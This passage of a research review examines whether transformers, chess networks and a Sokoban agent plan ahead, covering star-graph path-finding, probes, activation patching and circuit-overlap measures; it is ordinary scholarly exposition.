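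Having the models write the path in reverse, starting at the target, worked much better. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the task, because finding each node takes a single lookup. So the order of the written steps matters as well as their number. A model that writes the path from the centre outwards has to make the hardest decision first, before it has written any of the text that could help.

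The cheat can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first node, so their models never saw part of the correct path, but the small transformer still failed at depth 4. The lack of credit for partial progress seems to be enough to prevent learning. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because both found that transformers trained from scratch fail at depth 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe these graphs as having paths of five nodes because they count the centre.

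Ordinary text could teach a similar shortcut, as in the earlier example of "an" before "accountant". Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories teach such a shortcut, because a model can learn to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has already read without learning to invent a backstory that sets up the resolution. They did not test this.

### Training a model to predict its next state

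If the training objective causes the failure, a different objective should be able to fix it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, offer some of the clearest evidence for this. Their method, NextLat, trains the transformer to predict the next token as usual, and alongside it trains a small second network. This network receives the transformer's final activations at one token, together with the token that comes next, and has to predict the transformer's final activations at that next token. The combined loss, which training tries to reduce, is

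L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL.

L_token is the ordinary next-token loss, L_state measures how far the predicted activations are from the actual ones, and L_KL measures how much the next-token probabilities from the two sets of activations differ. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the added terms count.

The second network has no access to the list of edges. To predict what the transformer will compute after node 8, it needs information about the rest of that arm, which it can get only from the transformer's activations at the previous node. Training therefore encourages the transformer to store information about the path ahead, which looking up one edge at a time would not provide. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

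Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 training graphs, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had, and tested three shapes of graph: two arms of nine nodes each, five arms of four, and seven arms of six. NextLat found close to 100% of the paths for every shape. Ordinary training did not, and neither did an objective that predicts several future tokens at once. The Belief State Transformer, which needs more computation, solved the first two shapes but began to fail on the third.

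These results involve more steps than the five that fine-tuned models discovered from answers alone, but the conditions were easier in one respect, because NextLat trains on the full path and the researchers set the number of future states it predicts so that the target was always within range of the centre. Xu and colleagues object that methods of this kind build in knowledge of the task, and so don't show whether a model would discover the method in ordinary training. The benefit for general language models is also unclear. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average accuracy on standard language benchmarks from 58.82% to 59.21% at best.

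### Joining short paths in parallel

Tracing back one edge at a time is not the fastest way to follow a long path. Suppose a path has nine nodes, so that eight steps lead from one end to the other, and each node initially stores only the node one step ahead. In the first round, every node copies what the next node has stored, and so learns which node is two steps ahead. In the second round, it copies from the node two steps ahead and reaches four steps, and in the third it copies from the node four steps ahead and reaches eight. Each round doubles the distance, so r rounds cover 2ʳ steps:

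| Round | Steps ahead that each node has stored |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |

The number of dependent steps in a task therefore depends on the method. Tracing back takes eight steps here and joining takes three, but joining requires work at every node of the graph at once, including those on the wrong arms. A transformer is well suited to this because each layer processes all positions in parallel.

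Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found evidence that small transformers learn to join paths in this way. They trained a six-layer model to name the next node on a path through a graph whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. By changing attention weights and parts of the input, they reconstructed which information the model combined in each layer. In models that had learned the task, joining paths explained almost all the examples they examined. The models didn't always combine the longest paths available, which wasn't necessary because they had more layers than the training graphs required.

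The training data made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, the target is usually only a step or two away, and a model trained on them did badly on longer paths. The researchers therefore built a balanced set in which every distance was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect at distances of up to 20. A model trained only on distances of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

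Training became less reliable as the graphs grew, and using larger models did not help. The models found the task easier when they could write down the nodes they had visited, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach future transformers to search. Frontier models have since solved competition tasks with hundreds of actions by reasoning in writing, so that forecast now looks too broad, though it may still hold for search within a single forward pass.

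### What a network could do and what training finds

No fixed number of layers is enough for paths of every length. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work by Sanford and colleagues suggesting that the number of layers a transformer needs to tell whether two nodes are connected grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph. If each layer could complete one round of joining, eight layers would cover 2⁸ = 256 steps.

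The small transformer in the star-graph study had eight layers and learned to find paths of only three steps. Versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps, as did versions with more attention heads or longer activation vectors. A 32-layer model should be able to trace back four steps even at one edge per layer, so a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for the failure.

Changing how the same network is trained gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues first trained the eight-layer transformer to write out the backward path, then removed the written nodes one at a time until it had to give the answer directly. With two arms, it then solved graphs of depth 6 in a single forward pass, so its weights could represent a six-step method, even though training on answers alone had produced only a three-step one. It failed at depth 7, and with three or more arms it got no further than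 depth 3, so capacity does limit it in some cases.

This distinction also reconciles most of the findings above. Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long paths in training, so a model could learn to take one step, then two, and build up from there. They measured how far a transformer can look ahead with helpful training. Xu and colleagues deliberately prevented this gradual learning, so they measured what a transformer discovers when a partly correct method gets no credit. Training on ordinary text probably falls somewhere between the two, since it contains easy and hard problems but not in order of difficulty.

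Writing out the steps eases the limits on both computation and learning. A model that writes the path backwards needs only enough layers for one lookup, however long the path is. When the training data includes the written steps, the model can also learn from each one, which is why the Qwen models mastered 20 steps so quickly. The argument that models can't plan because they spend constant time on each token concerns only the limit on computation, but in these experiments the models usually reached the limit on learning first.

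Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose opaque serial depth as a measure of the limit on computation for any architecture. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that in a standard transformer it is proportional to the number of layers. Both papers address whether people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, which becomes harder if the model can do long computations unseen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm calculates an upper bound on this depth, so a high value means only that a network might carry out a long hidden computation. The star-graph results suggest that a trained model's actual computation can fall well short of such a bound.

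### Looking for future actions in Blocksworld models

Bohnet and colleagues point out that an arrangement of blocks in Blocksworld is a star graph, with the table at the centre and each tower as an arm. A formal description of the problem lists in scrambled order which block is on which, so a solver has to follow a chain of these facts to find out what covers a buried block. Gemini 3 Pro could do this in written reasoning, but that does not show whether a model can look ahead in Blocksworld without it. Researchers have to examine activations to find that out.

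Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, tried this with two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. They fine-tuned the models on shortest plans for problems with four to six blocks. To simplify the task, they gave the model the correct plan so far and the kind of action to take at each step, so it only had to fill in which block to pick up or where to put it. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six actions, the models completed 61% and 63% of the plans. The researchers then examined 400 problems that the models had solved.

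Men and colleagues trained probes to predict later answers from the activations at earlier steps. At the first step, a probe on the Llama model predicted the sixth answer with an accuracy of 0.51, much higher than random guessing among the six block colours would achieve. Accuracy was higher for answers nearer to the current step. The researchers conclude that the models encode a few decisions in advance.

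The prompt may account for part of this result. The last action of a shortest plan always completes some condition of the goal, and the goal is in the prompt. A probe could therefore predict much of the sixth answer from the model's representation of the goal, even if the model had not yet worked out any later actions. Comparing this probe with one trained only on the text of the goal would help separate these explanations.

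In another experiment, the researchers prevented the model from attending to the blocks named in all earlier actions, then restored one action at a time. Restoring the second action alone raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24 in Vicuna. Men and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the model doesn't choose each action only for its immediate effect. But a model that chose one action at a time would also need information about earlier actions, because they determine where the blocks are now. A more direct test of planning would be to change the representation of a future action and check whether the actions before it changed to suit, much like the experiments that injected "green" into Haiku.

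Other probes read the current arrangement of the blocks from the activations, so these models represent intermediate states to some extent. The probes were less accurate later in the plan, which suggests that the models gradually lost track of the blocks. Recent actions also tended to influence the next action most, and Men and colleagues describe the models' ability to look ahead as still relatively preliminary.

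### Frontier models with written reasoning switched off

More recent tests cover much stronger models but look only at their answers. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how well frontier models do on a range of benchmarks when they must answer without written reasoning. One benchmark increases the number of hops in a problem, where a hop is a link in a chain, like the one from Dallas to Texas. The best models could reliably follow data over five or six hops. GPT-5.4 reached similar depths of five to seven on star graphs, but the tasks differ, and success on star graphs only required beating chance at each depth. Even with examples, GPT-5.4's average skill at depth 6 was 0.63.

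The researchers also tried repeating the question in the prompt, which gives a model more positions at which to compute but adds no written steps or layers. On a causal-reasoning benchmark, 50 repetitions raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by about 20 percentage points, from 23.7%. They lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's score by about 8 points and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. Some models can evidently use the extra positions, perhaps to do more work in parallel, so a score without written reasoning depends on how the prompt is laid out.

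Models are getting better at tasks without written reasoning, but more slowly than with it. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a Redwood Research post about the same study, compares its trend with an earlier result from Kwa and colleagues, who found that the horizon for software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, doubling took about twice as long. The post attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to reasoning in text, and a smaller share to what models can do in a single forward pass. Some of the benchmarks also include questions that test factual recall, so part of the slower trend may reflect what newer models have memorised rather than how many steps they can take.

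## Chess and Sokoban networks that look ahead

In the path-finding tests, the best language models could follow chains of only about five to seven steps without written reasoning. Networks trained to play a single game are easier to study, because researchers can look for well-defined future moves in their activations. Strong chess programs usually combine a neural network with a search program, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. Researchers have studied the network on its own to test whether it also looks ahead.

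### A later move inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined only the network that chooses moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Given a position, it assigns every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Without search, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine the activations at each square separately.

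Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers selected ones that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed the puzzles that Leela itself failed, since it might not represent the right continuation when it gets the answer wrong. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

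In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the chess network Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a slightly altered version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how this changed the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

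In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set to zero only the weight with which the first square attends to the third. This reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and it generally had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together.

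Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. In puzzles with longer continuations, the researchers stopped the heads that match the piece being moved from carrying information out of the third move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network also uses the consequences of the third move.

A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The puzzles suited this test because Leela had solved all of them and each had one best continuation. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply also landed on the square the player had just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest.

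### Longer sequences and familiar patterns

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though better than with a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The same head in layer 12 appeared to carry information back from the fifth move as well as the third.

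Leela might produce these results by recognising a familiar combination. Sacrificing a knight to open a line for a rook is a known way to force checkmate, and a stored pattern of it would include the square where the rook lands. Patching that square would disrupt the pattern even if the network had not worked through the moves.

One head serves several distances, which suggests that Leela uses something more general than a list of memorised combinations. But the head responds most strongly to one pattern, in which the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. The head also matters more when checkmate is near. Cruz concludes that the experiments don't show whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. It could also be doing something in between, such as linking short patterns that each cover a move and a reply.

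Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares continuations. Cruz looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one continuation often made the first move of the other more likely, so later moves from both continuations affect the choice. However, the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so reducing the support for one move makes the others more likely. So Leela could be scoring the two moves separately, without comparing the continuations or rejecting one because it fails.

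### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Leela can represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move ranked highest at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not.

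The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles Leela solved. Most correct continuations involved a sacrifice, but Leela usually chose a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was outweighing the look-ahead. When they steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same steering raised its score on a broader set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92%, although it caused some new failures. A wrong move is therefore not evidence that the network failed to look ahead. The complete engine also solves these puzzles given enough time to search, so search is still useful even though the network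 can look ahead without it.

### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's route

The network in the chess studies looks ahead a few moves, but a network that plays Sokoban can represent routes dozens of moves long. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the Sokoban network's design. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds activations from earlier steps back into its layers. It has no built-in planning algorithm and is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels. In the version that later studies examined, three layers run three times before each move. Each level has four boxes, and the player moves within an eight-by-eight grid.

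Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

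To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels, where every level had a short route and a longer one. The agent had to choose a route for itself in one set and for a box in the other. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the longer one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the longer route. The controls used random vectors of similar size.

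| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the longer route, so the agent had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels that the agent can't solve greedily. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the activations to redirect a box, the agent pushed it in the new direction 49% of the time. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The lower figure includes attempts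 to redirect a box to where it would get stuck, which the agent tended to avoid.

### Extra computation before the first move

Leela has 15 layers in which to choose a move, and it processes each position from scratch. In the Sokoban network, the output of the third layer returns to the first, so running the three layers three times gives nine layers of computation in sequence. The activations also carry over to the next move. If researchers show the agent the starting board for k extra steps before letting it act, the number of layers it can use in sequence before its first move is

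9(k + 1).

Five extra steps give the recurrent network 54 layers of computation instead of nine, with no additional weights. A transformer language model has to generate tokens to gain extra steps, whereas the recurrent network feeds its activations directly back into itself.

The Sokoban agent benefits from the extra computation. Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps, which allowed 15 more runs through its layers, and decoded its plan after each run. The plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7% and helped more on levels with longer solutions. The agent solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, a mistake that can be impossible to undo.

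The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other comparable moments. When the researchers forced it to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions of the agent that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these versions stood still in place of much of the circling.

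The researchers adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on larger ones no matter how many extra steps it was given. In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) multiplied by 1.4 the strength of the connections that extend a route, and the network then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. This suggests that long routes had been failing partly because the network's signals were too weak to sustain them.

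### How the Sokoban network chooses between routes

The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once and scored them, though the researchers had low confidence in this result. The benefit of extra steps also didn't correlate with the number of states that A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine. The 2025 study examined the weights directly and did find a way the network chooses between routes.

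Some groups of activations, which the researchers call path channels, each represent one direction of movement. A high value at a square means the agent will push a box from there in that direction. Learned connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form.

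Routes that would send the same box in different directions suppress each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one shut down the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

This is close to search as defined earlier, since the agent generates alternative routes, drops those that fail and selects one that remains. But the agent doesn't appear to compare complete plans by their outcomes. It tends to prefer shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the path channels don't record a route's length. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. There is weaker evidence that the agent systematically compares whole solutions.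 Bush and colleagues show it abandoning one plan for a better one, but only in selected examples.

The chess and Sokoban networks can both look several moves ahead without an external search program. They represent future moves and use them to choose the next one. The Sokoban studies also show alternatives competing inside the network. The chess studies do not establish how much Leela compares continuations and how much it relies on familiar patterns.

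### Why the results do not carry over directly to language models

Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Leela's training rewarded it for matching the moves that a search program had favoured. Bush and colleagues' agent learned from 250 million moves of Sokoban, a game in which one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Ordinary text prediction rewards a model much less for working out distant consequences. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

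Both networks also receive the complete current position before every move, and their activations have a fixed place for each square. The Sokoban network can extend a route from square to square using the same learned connections everywhere on the board. A language model solving a block puzzle isn't given such a board, so it has to work out the arrangement from the text and update it after each action, which GPT-4 often failed to do. Most writing has no fixed set of states and actions to represent.

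The chess result is still a good reason to look for similar mechanisms in language models, and *Where's the Plan?* cites it as part of its motivation for studying couplets. Bush and colleagues also liken how their agent revises its plans to how DeepSeek R1 corrects itself in written reasoning. Both learned to do this through reinforcement learning. But R1's corrections appear in its text, so they are not evidence that it can revise a plan within its activations.

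## One capacity or several: the cases compared

The table puts the same five questions to all five cases and adds the kind of evidence behind the answers.

| Case | Goal present early | Intermediate states | Alternatives compared | Dependent steps | Where it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyming couplets | A word in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly only a sound in open models | None found | Not shown | About four | Activations, across several passes | Causal intervention and probes |
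| Block-stacking tests, 2022–2024 | In the prompt | Partly, in two small models | Not shown | Up to 16 actions in the main test | Passes that write the plan, plus hidden reasoning in o1-preview | Behaviour, with probes and some interventions in two small models |
| Competition tasks | In the prompt | Probably, in written reasoning | Unknown | Hundreds of actions | Written reasoning | Behaviour only |
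| Path-finding without written steps | In the prompt | Probably, judging by the errors | Not needed | Up to eight for language models in star graphs | One forward pass | Behaviour, with interventions in small models |
| Chess and Sokoban networks | Later moves and routes | Squares along the way | Routes compete in Sokoban, unclear in chess | Several moves in chess, dozens in Sokoban | One pass in chess, repeated passes in Sokoban | Causal intervention and probes |

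The step counts are only roughly comparable. For the puzzles, each step is an action in the plan, and a model can work out many of these actions one at a time as it writes.

In couplets, unlike the other cases, the model has to choose its own goal, and it can then keep that goal unchanged until the end of the line. This is probably why researchers have found no intermediate states in the couplet case. In a block puzzle or a star graph, each step depends on the result of the one before.

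Systems complete the longest chains of steps when they can extend their computation by writing text or running their layers again. Without those options, language models have managed about four steps in a couplet and up to eight in a star graph. The gap between rhymes and hard puzzles could therefore come from the length of the chain as well as the kind of planning.

The evidence is also uneven. Researchers have looked inside networks mostly for couplets and games, while for competition tasks, where language models plan best, they have little more than the finished plans. Comparing a mechanism in one case with a score in another can't show whether both cases use the same mechanism. Evidence varies in quality even within one network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained several probes on their Sokoban agent, but only the probe for box direction had a strong causal effect.

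### Different computations and different machinery

The claim that rhyming and block-stacking require different computations is easy to confuse with the claim that a language model uses unrelated parts of its network for them.

We can infer from the tasks that they require different computations. To stack blocks without a memorised plan, a model has to work out how each action changes the arrangement, which it doesn't have to do to choose a rhyme.

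The claim about machinery doesn't follow from this. One computer processor can run both a spelling checker and a chess program. Similarly, an attention head that copies information from an earlier position might fetch a rhyme sound in one prompt and the location of a block in another. A network can also do two similar computations in different places. Only evidence from inside a model can show which happens.

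### Three views of planning

On the single-ability view, planning is one skill that grows in horizon and complexity, and a couplet is an easy case of it. Maar and colleagues come close to this view when they call implicit planning a general mechanism. They point out that people are often poor at planning in general but still prepare what they are about to say, so a simple form of planning can exist where a complex form fails. Xu and colleagues offer another argument, though they don't apply it to couplets. A longer path through a star graph only requires repeating the same step more times, and models trained on one depth could handle somewhat greater depths. If a planning horizon can grow this way within one task, it might also grow across tasks.

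Hanna and Ameisen hold that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, and they call the result "piecemeal planning abilities". Training rewards a model for predicting text, so the model learns to prepare for a later word where this improves its predictions most. They say that whether a model plans on a given task depends on the model's capacity, the task's complexity, and how common and important the task is in training. English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an" but seldom requires a rhyme.

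On the search-only view, a system plans only if it represents how actions change states and compares sequences of them. Kambhampati and colleagues came close to this view in 2024, when they distinguished knowledge about planning from the ability to assemble a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. A good argument for the view is that earlier programs wrote rhymed verse with fairly simple tools, as Maar and colleagues themselves note. But on a strict version of the view, a model that solves every Blocksworld problem by first putting all the blocks on the table would not be planning, even though planning researchers would accept all its plans.

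Part of the disagreement is about how to use a word, and no experiment can settle that. The views also lead to different expectations about what happens inside a language model:

| | Single ability | Separate mechanisms | Only search counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuits | Rhyming and block-stacking share more than either shares with tasks that need no planning | They share no more than other pairs of language tasks do | Block-stacking uses parts for states and comparisons that rhyming doesn't |
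| Transfer | Training on either task helps the other | Training helps only tasks with similar content | Training on search helps other search tasks, but training on couplets doesn't |
| Order with scale | Short, simple tasks come first | Common, useful tasks come first | Search develops independently of rhyme planning, if at all |
| Damage to one mechanism | Both tasks suffer, the harder one more | Only one task suffers | Damage to state tracking leaves rhyming intact |

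The order in which abilities appear is weak evidence, because common tasks are often simple too. A better comparison would use a rare but simple task and a common but complex one.

Disabling parts of a model is more informative, provided that researchers look for damage that impairs each task without the other. If a model with one part disabled fails at block puzzles but still rhymes, the two tasks could depend on the same ability, with the puzzles needing more of it. But if disabling a different part ruined the rhymes and spared the puzzles, a difference in difficulty could no longer explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities in the human brain are separate.

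### Evidence from articles, answers and code

Hanna and Ameisen base their conclusion on Qwen-3, which uses features for the upcoming noun to choose an article but usually retrieves a rhyme only near the end of the line. The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chooses articles this way but seldom plans a whole line in advance, so a model that can do one task can't necessarily do the other.

The mechanisms still have something in common. Successful planning circuits often contain features for the planned word, which activate other features that select a suitable context. The features for the planned word seem simply to represent that word, whether or not the model is planning. A model could therefore use the same representation of "accountant" in many tasks, and need separate mechanisms only to choose the article or phrase that fits it.

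A Spanish version of the article task shows how hard it is to choose between the views. The model had to write "el" or "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus), which requires the same kind of preparation as "a" or "an". These experiments were less successful than the English ones, and the features that became active represented the noun in English, where nouns have no grammatical gender. This result fits the separate-mechanisms view, because skill with English articles didn't carry over to Spanish ones. But a supporter of the single-ability view could reply that the model prepared the noun in a form that lacked its gender.

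The growth of these abilities with scale also doesn't show whether they are one capacity or several. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning develops before backward planning. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer planning features were active when the model wrongly chose "a" than when it correctly chose "an". The largest model had many active in both cases. The skill therefore seems to grow gradually within a single task, which is consistent with both views.

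Maar and colleagues found a clearer separation in Gemma2 9B. The two heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers a question. For question answering, a head in layer 39 seems particularly important, and most of the relevant processing happens in later layers. The researchers conclude that the two tasks use distinct circuits with a similar structure. They also claim that implicit planning is universal, but by this they mean that every model they tested does it, which is consistent with each model using more than one circuit.

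But different heads don't necessarily mean different ways of planning. The two tasks could use different heads because they need different information. To rhyme, the model has to get a sound from the previous line, and to answer a question, it has to work out a noun from the question's meaning. Also, the researchers traced the rhyme heads in only four couplets.

Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Given the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers classed this as improvisation. Across 60 short programming problems that the model could solve, they found planning in some and improvisation in others, and sometimes both for successive tokens in the same program.

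In one problem, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began its code with "digits" and then sorted the list. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "sort" just before the code began, the model started with "max" instead, never wrote "sort", and produced a program that failed its tests. The model therefore seems to have written "digits" because it was going to sort the list.

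Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, given by the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The researchers traced its plan to write the "2" in the formula back to a feature in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the problem statement. A first-layer feature has had little opportunity to combine information from the rest of the prompt, so it is unlikely to contain a plan for a particular digit. Suppressing the feature may only have changed how the model processed the problem.

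Gemma-2-2B seems to prepare later tokens when writing a program but not when writing a short couplet, which suggests that planning is not one ability. But part of this difference could come from the test, which looks for features that promote a specific later word. Under this test, a model that stored only the rhyme sound would count as improvising, although it would count as forward planning by the standard used in studies of larger open models.

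Nainani and colleagues also compared the base model with the instruction-tuned one, using only problems that the tuned model solved, so the base model could at best match it. The base model solved the problems that involved improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Instruction tuning may strengthen a common planning ability, or the planning problems may just be harder.

All the circuits in these studies come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the plans reach only a few words ahead. None of the tasks requires the model to find a sequence of actions that turns one state into another. At most, the studies show that different kinds of preparation for a later word can use different parts of a small model.

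### How much overlap counts as sharing

Researchers who compare circuits first have to decide which units to count. A circuit is the set of parts that matter most for a task, and those parts can be whole attention heads and layers or single neurons. A common measure of how far two circuits A and B overlap is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in either. If each circuit has 100 parts and they share 60, the index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

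*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used this measure to compare circuits for tasks such as addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions. With one method of finding circuits in Gemma-2 models, any two tasks' circuits overlapped by 0.62 to 1 when the units were whole components. At that level, the circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the one for working out which person in a sentence receives something. When the units were neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. Whether two tasks appear to share most of their circuits or very little can therefore depend on the choice of unit.

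Damage tests have the same problem. When circuits consisted of whole components, disabling another task's circuit usually harmed a task about as much as disabling its own circuit. If researchers disabled whole components important for couplets and a model then failed at block puzzles, the failure might not be evidence of a shared planning mechanism, since many other tasks could fail too.

Low overlap is also hard to interpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an average overlap of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for different versions of the same task, counting the strongest connections between parts. If rewording a task can change this much of its circuit, two tasks with an overlap of 0.4 could still depend on the same ability. Any comparison of rhyming with block-stacking therefore needs two baselines: the overlap between two versions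 of the couplet task, and the overlap between the couplet task and a task that needs no planning.

### A format that rhymes and reasoning share

The best evidence for shared machinery comes from larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers estimated how a small change in the activations h at one token affects the final layer's activations at that token and later ones. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 texts:

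J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  t′ ≥ t.

Combining J_ℓ with the model's output stage gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The researchers can use these directions to read which words are active in a layer and to replace one word with another.

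One experiment used a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". The model normally continues "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already active at the start of this line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". Because "fight" and "light" both rhyme with "night", a stored rhyme sound can't explain the switch from "coming" to "morning". The result passes the test that most of the couplet experiments don't attempt, though it is only one example.

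The same method works on intermediate steps of reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" was active, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another in successive layers.

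Planned words and intermediate results therefore seem to share a format. To test what happens without it, the researchers removed the ten most active of these directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero and lowered sonnet-writing scores to well below those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected.

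These results resemble what the single-ability view predicts, because damaging one format impaired both verse and multi-step reasoning. But translation and summarising also suffered, so the format is not specific to planning. Many mechanisms may use it as a notepad. The sonnets could also have become worse for reasons unrelated to rhyme, and the tests did not include a state-space problem.

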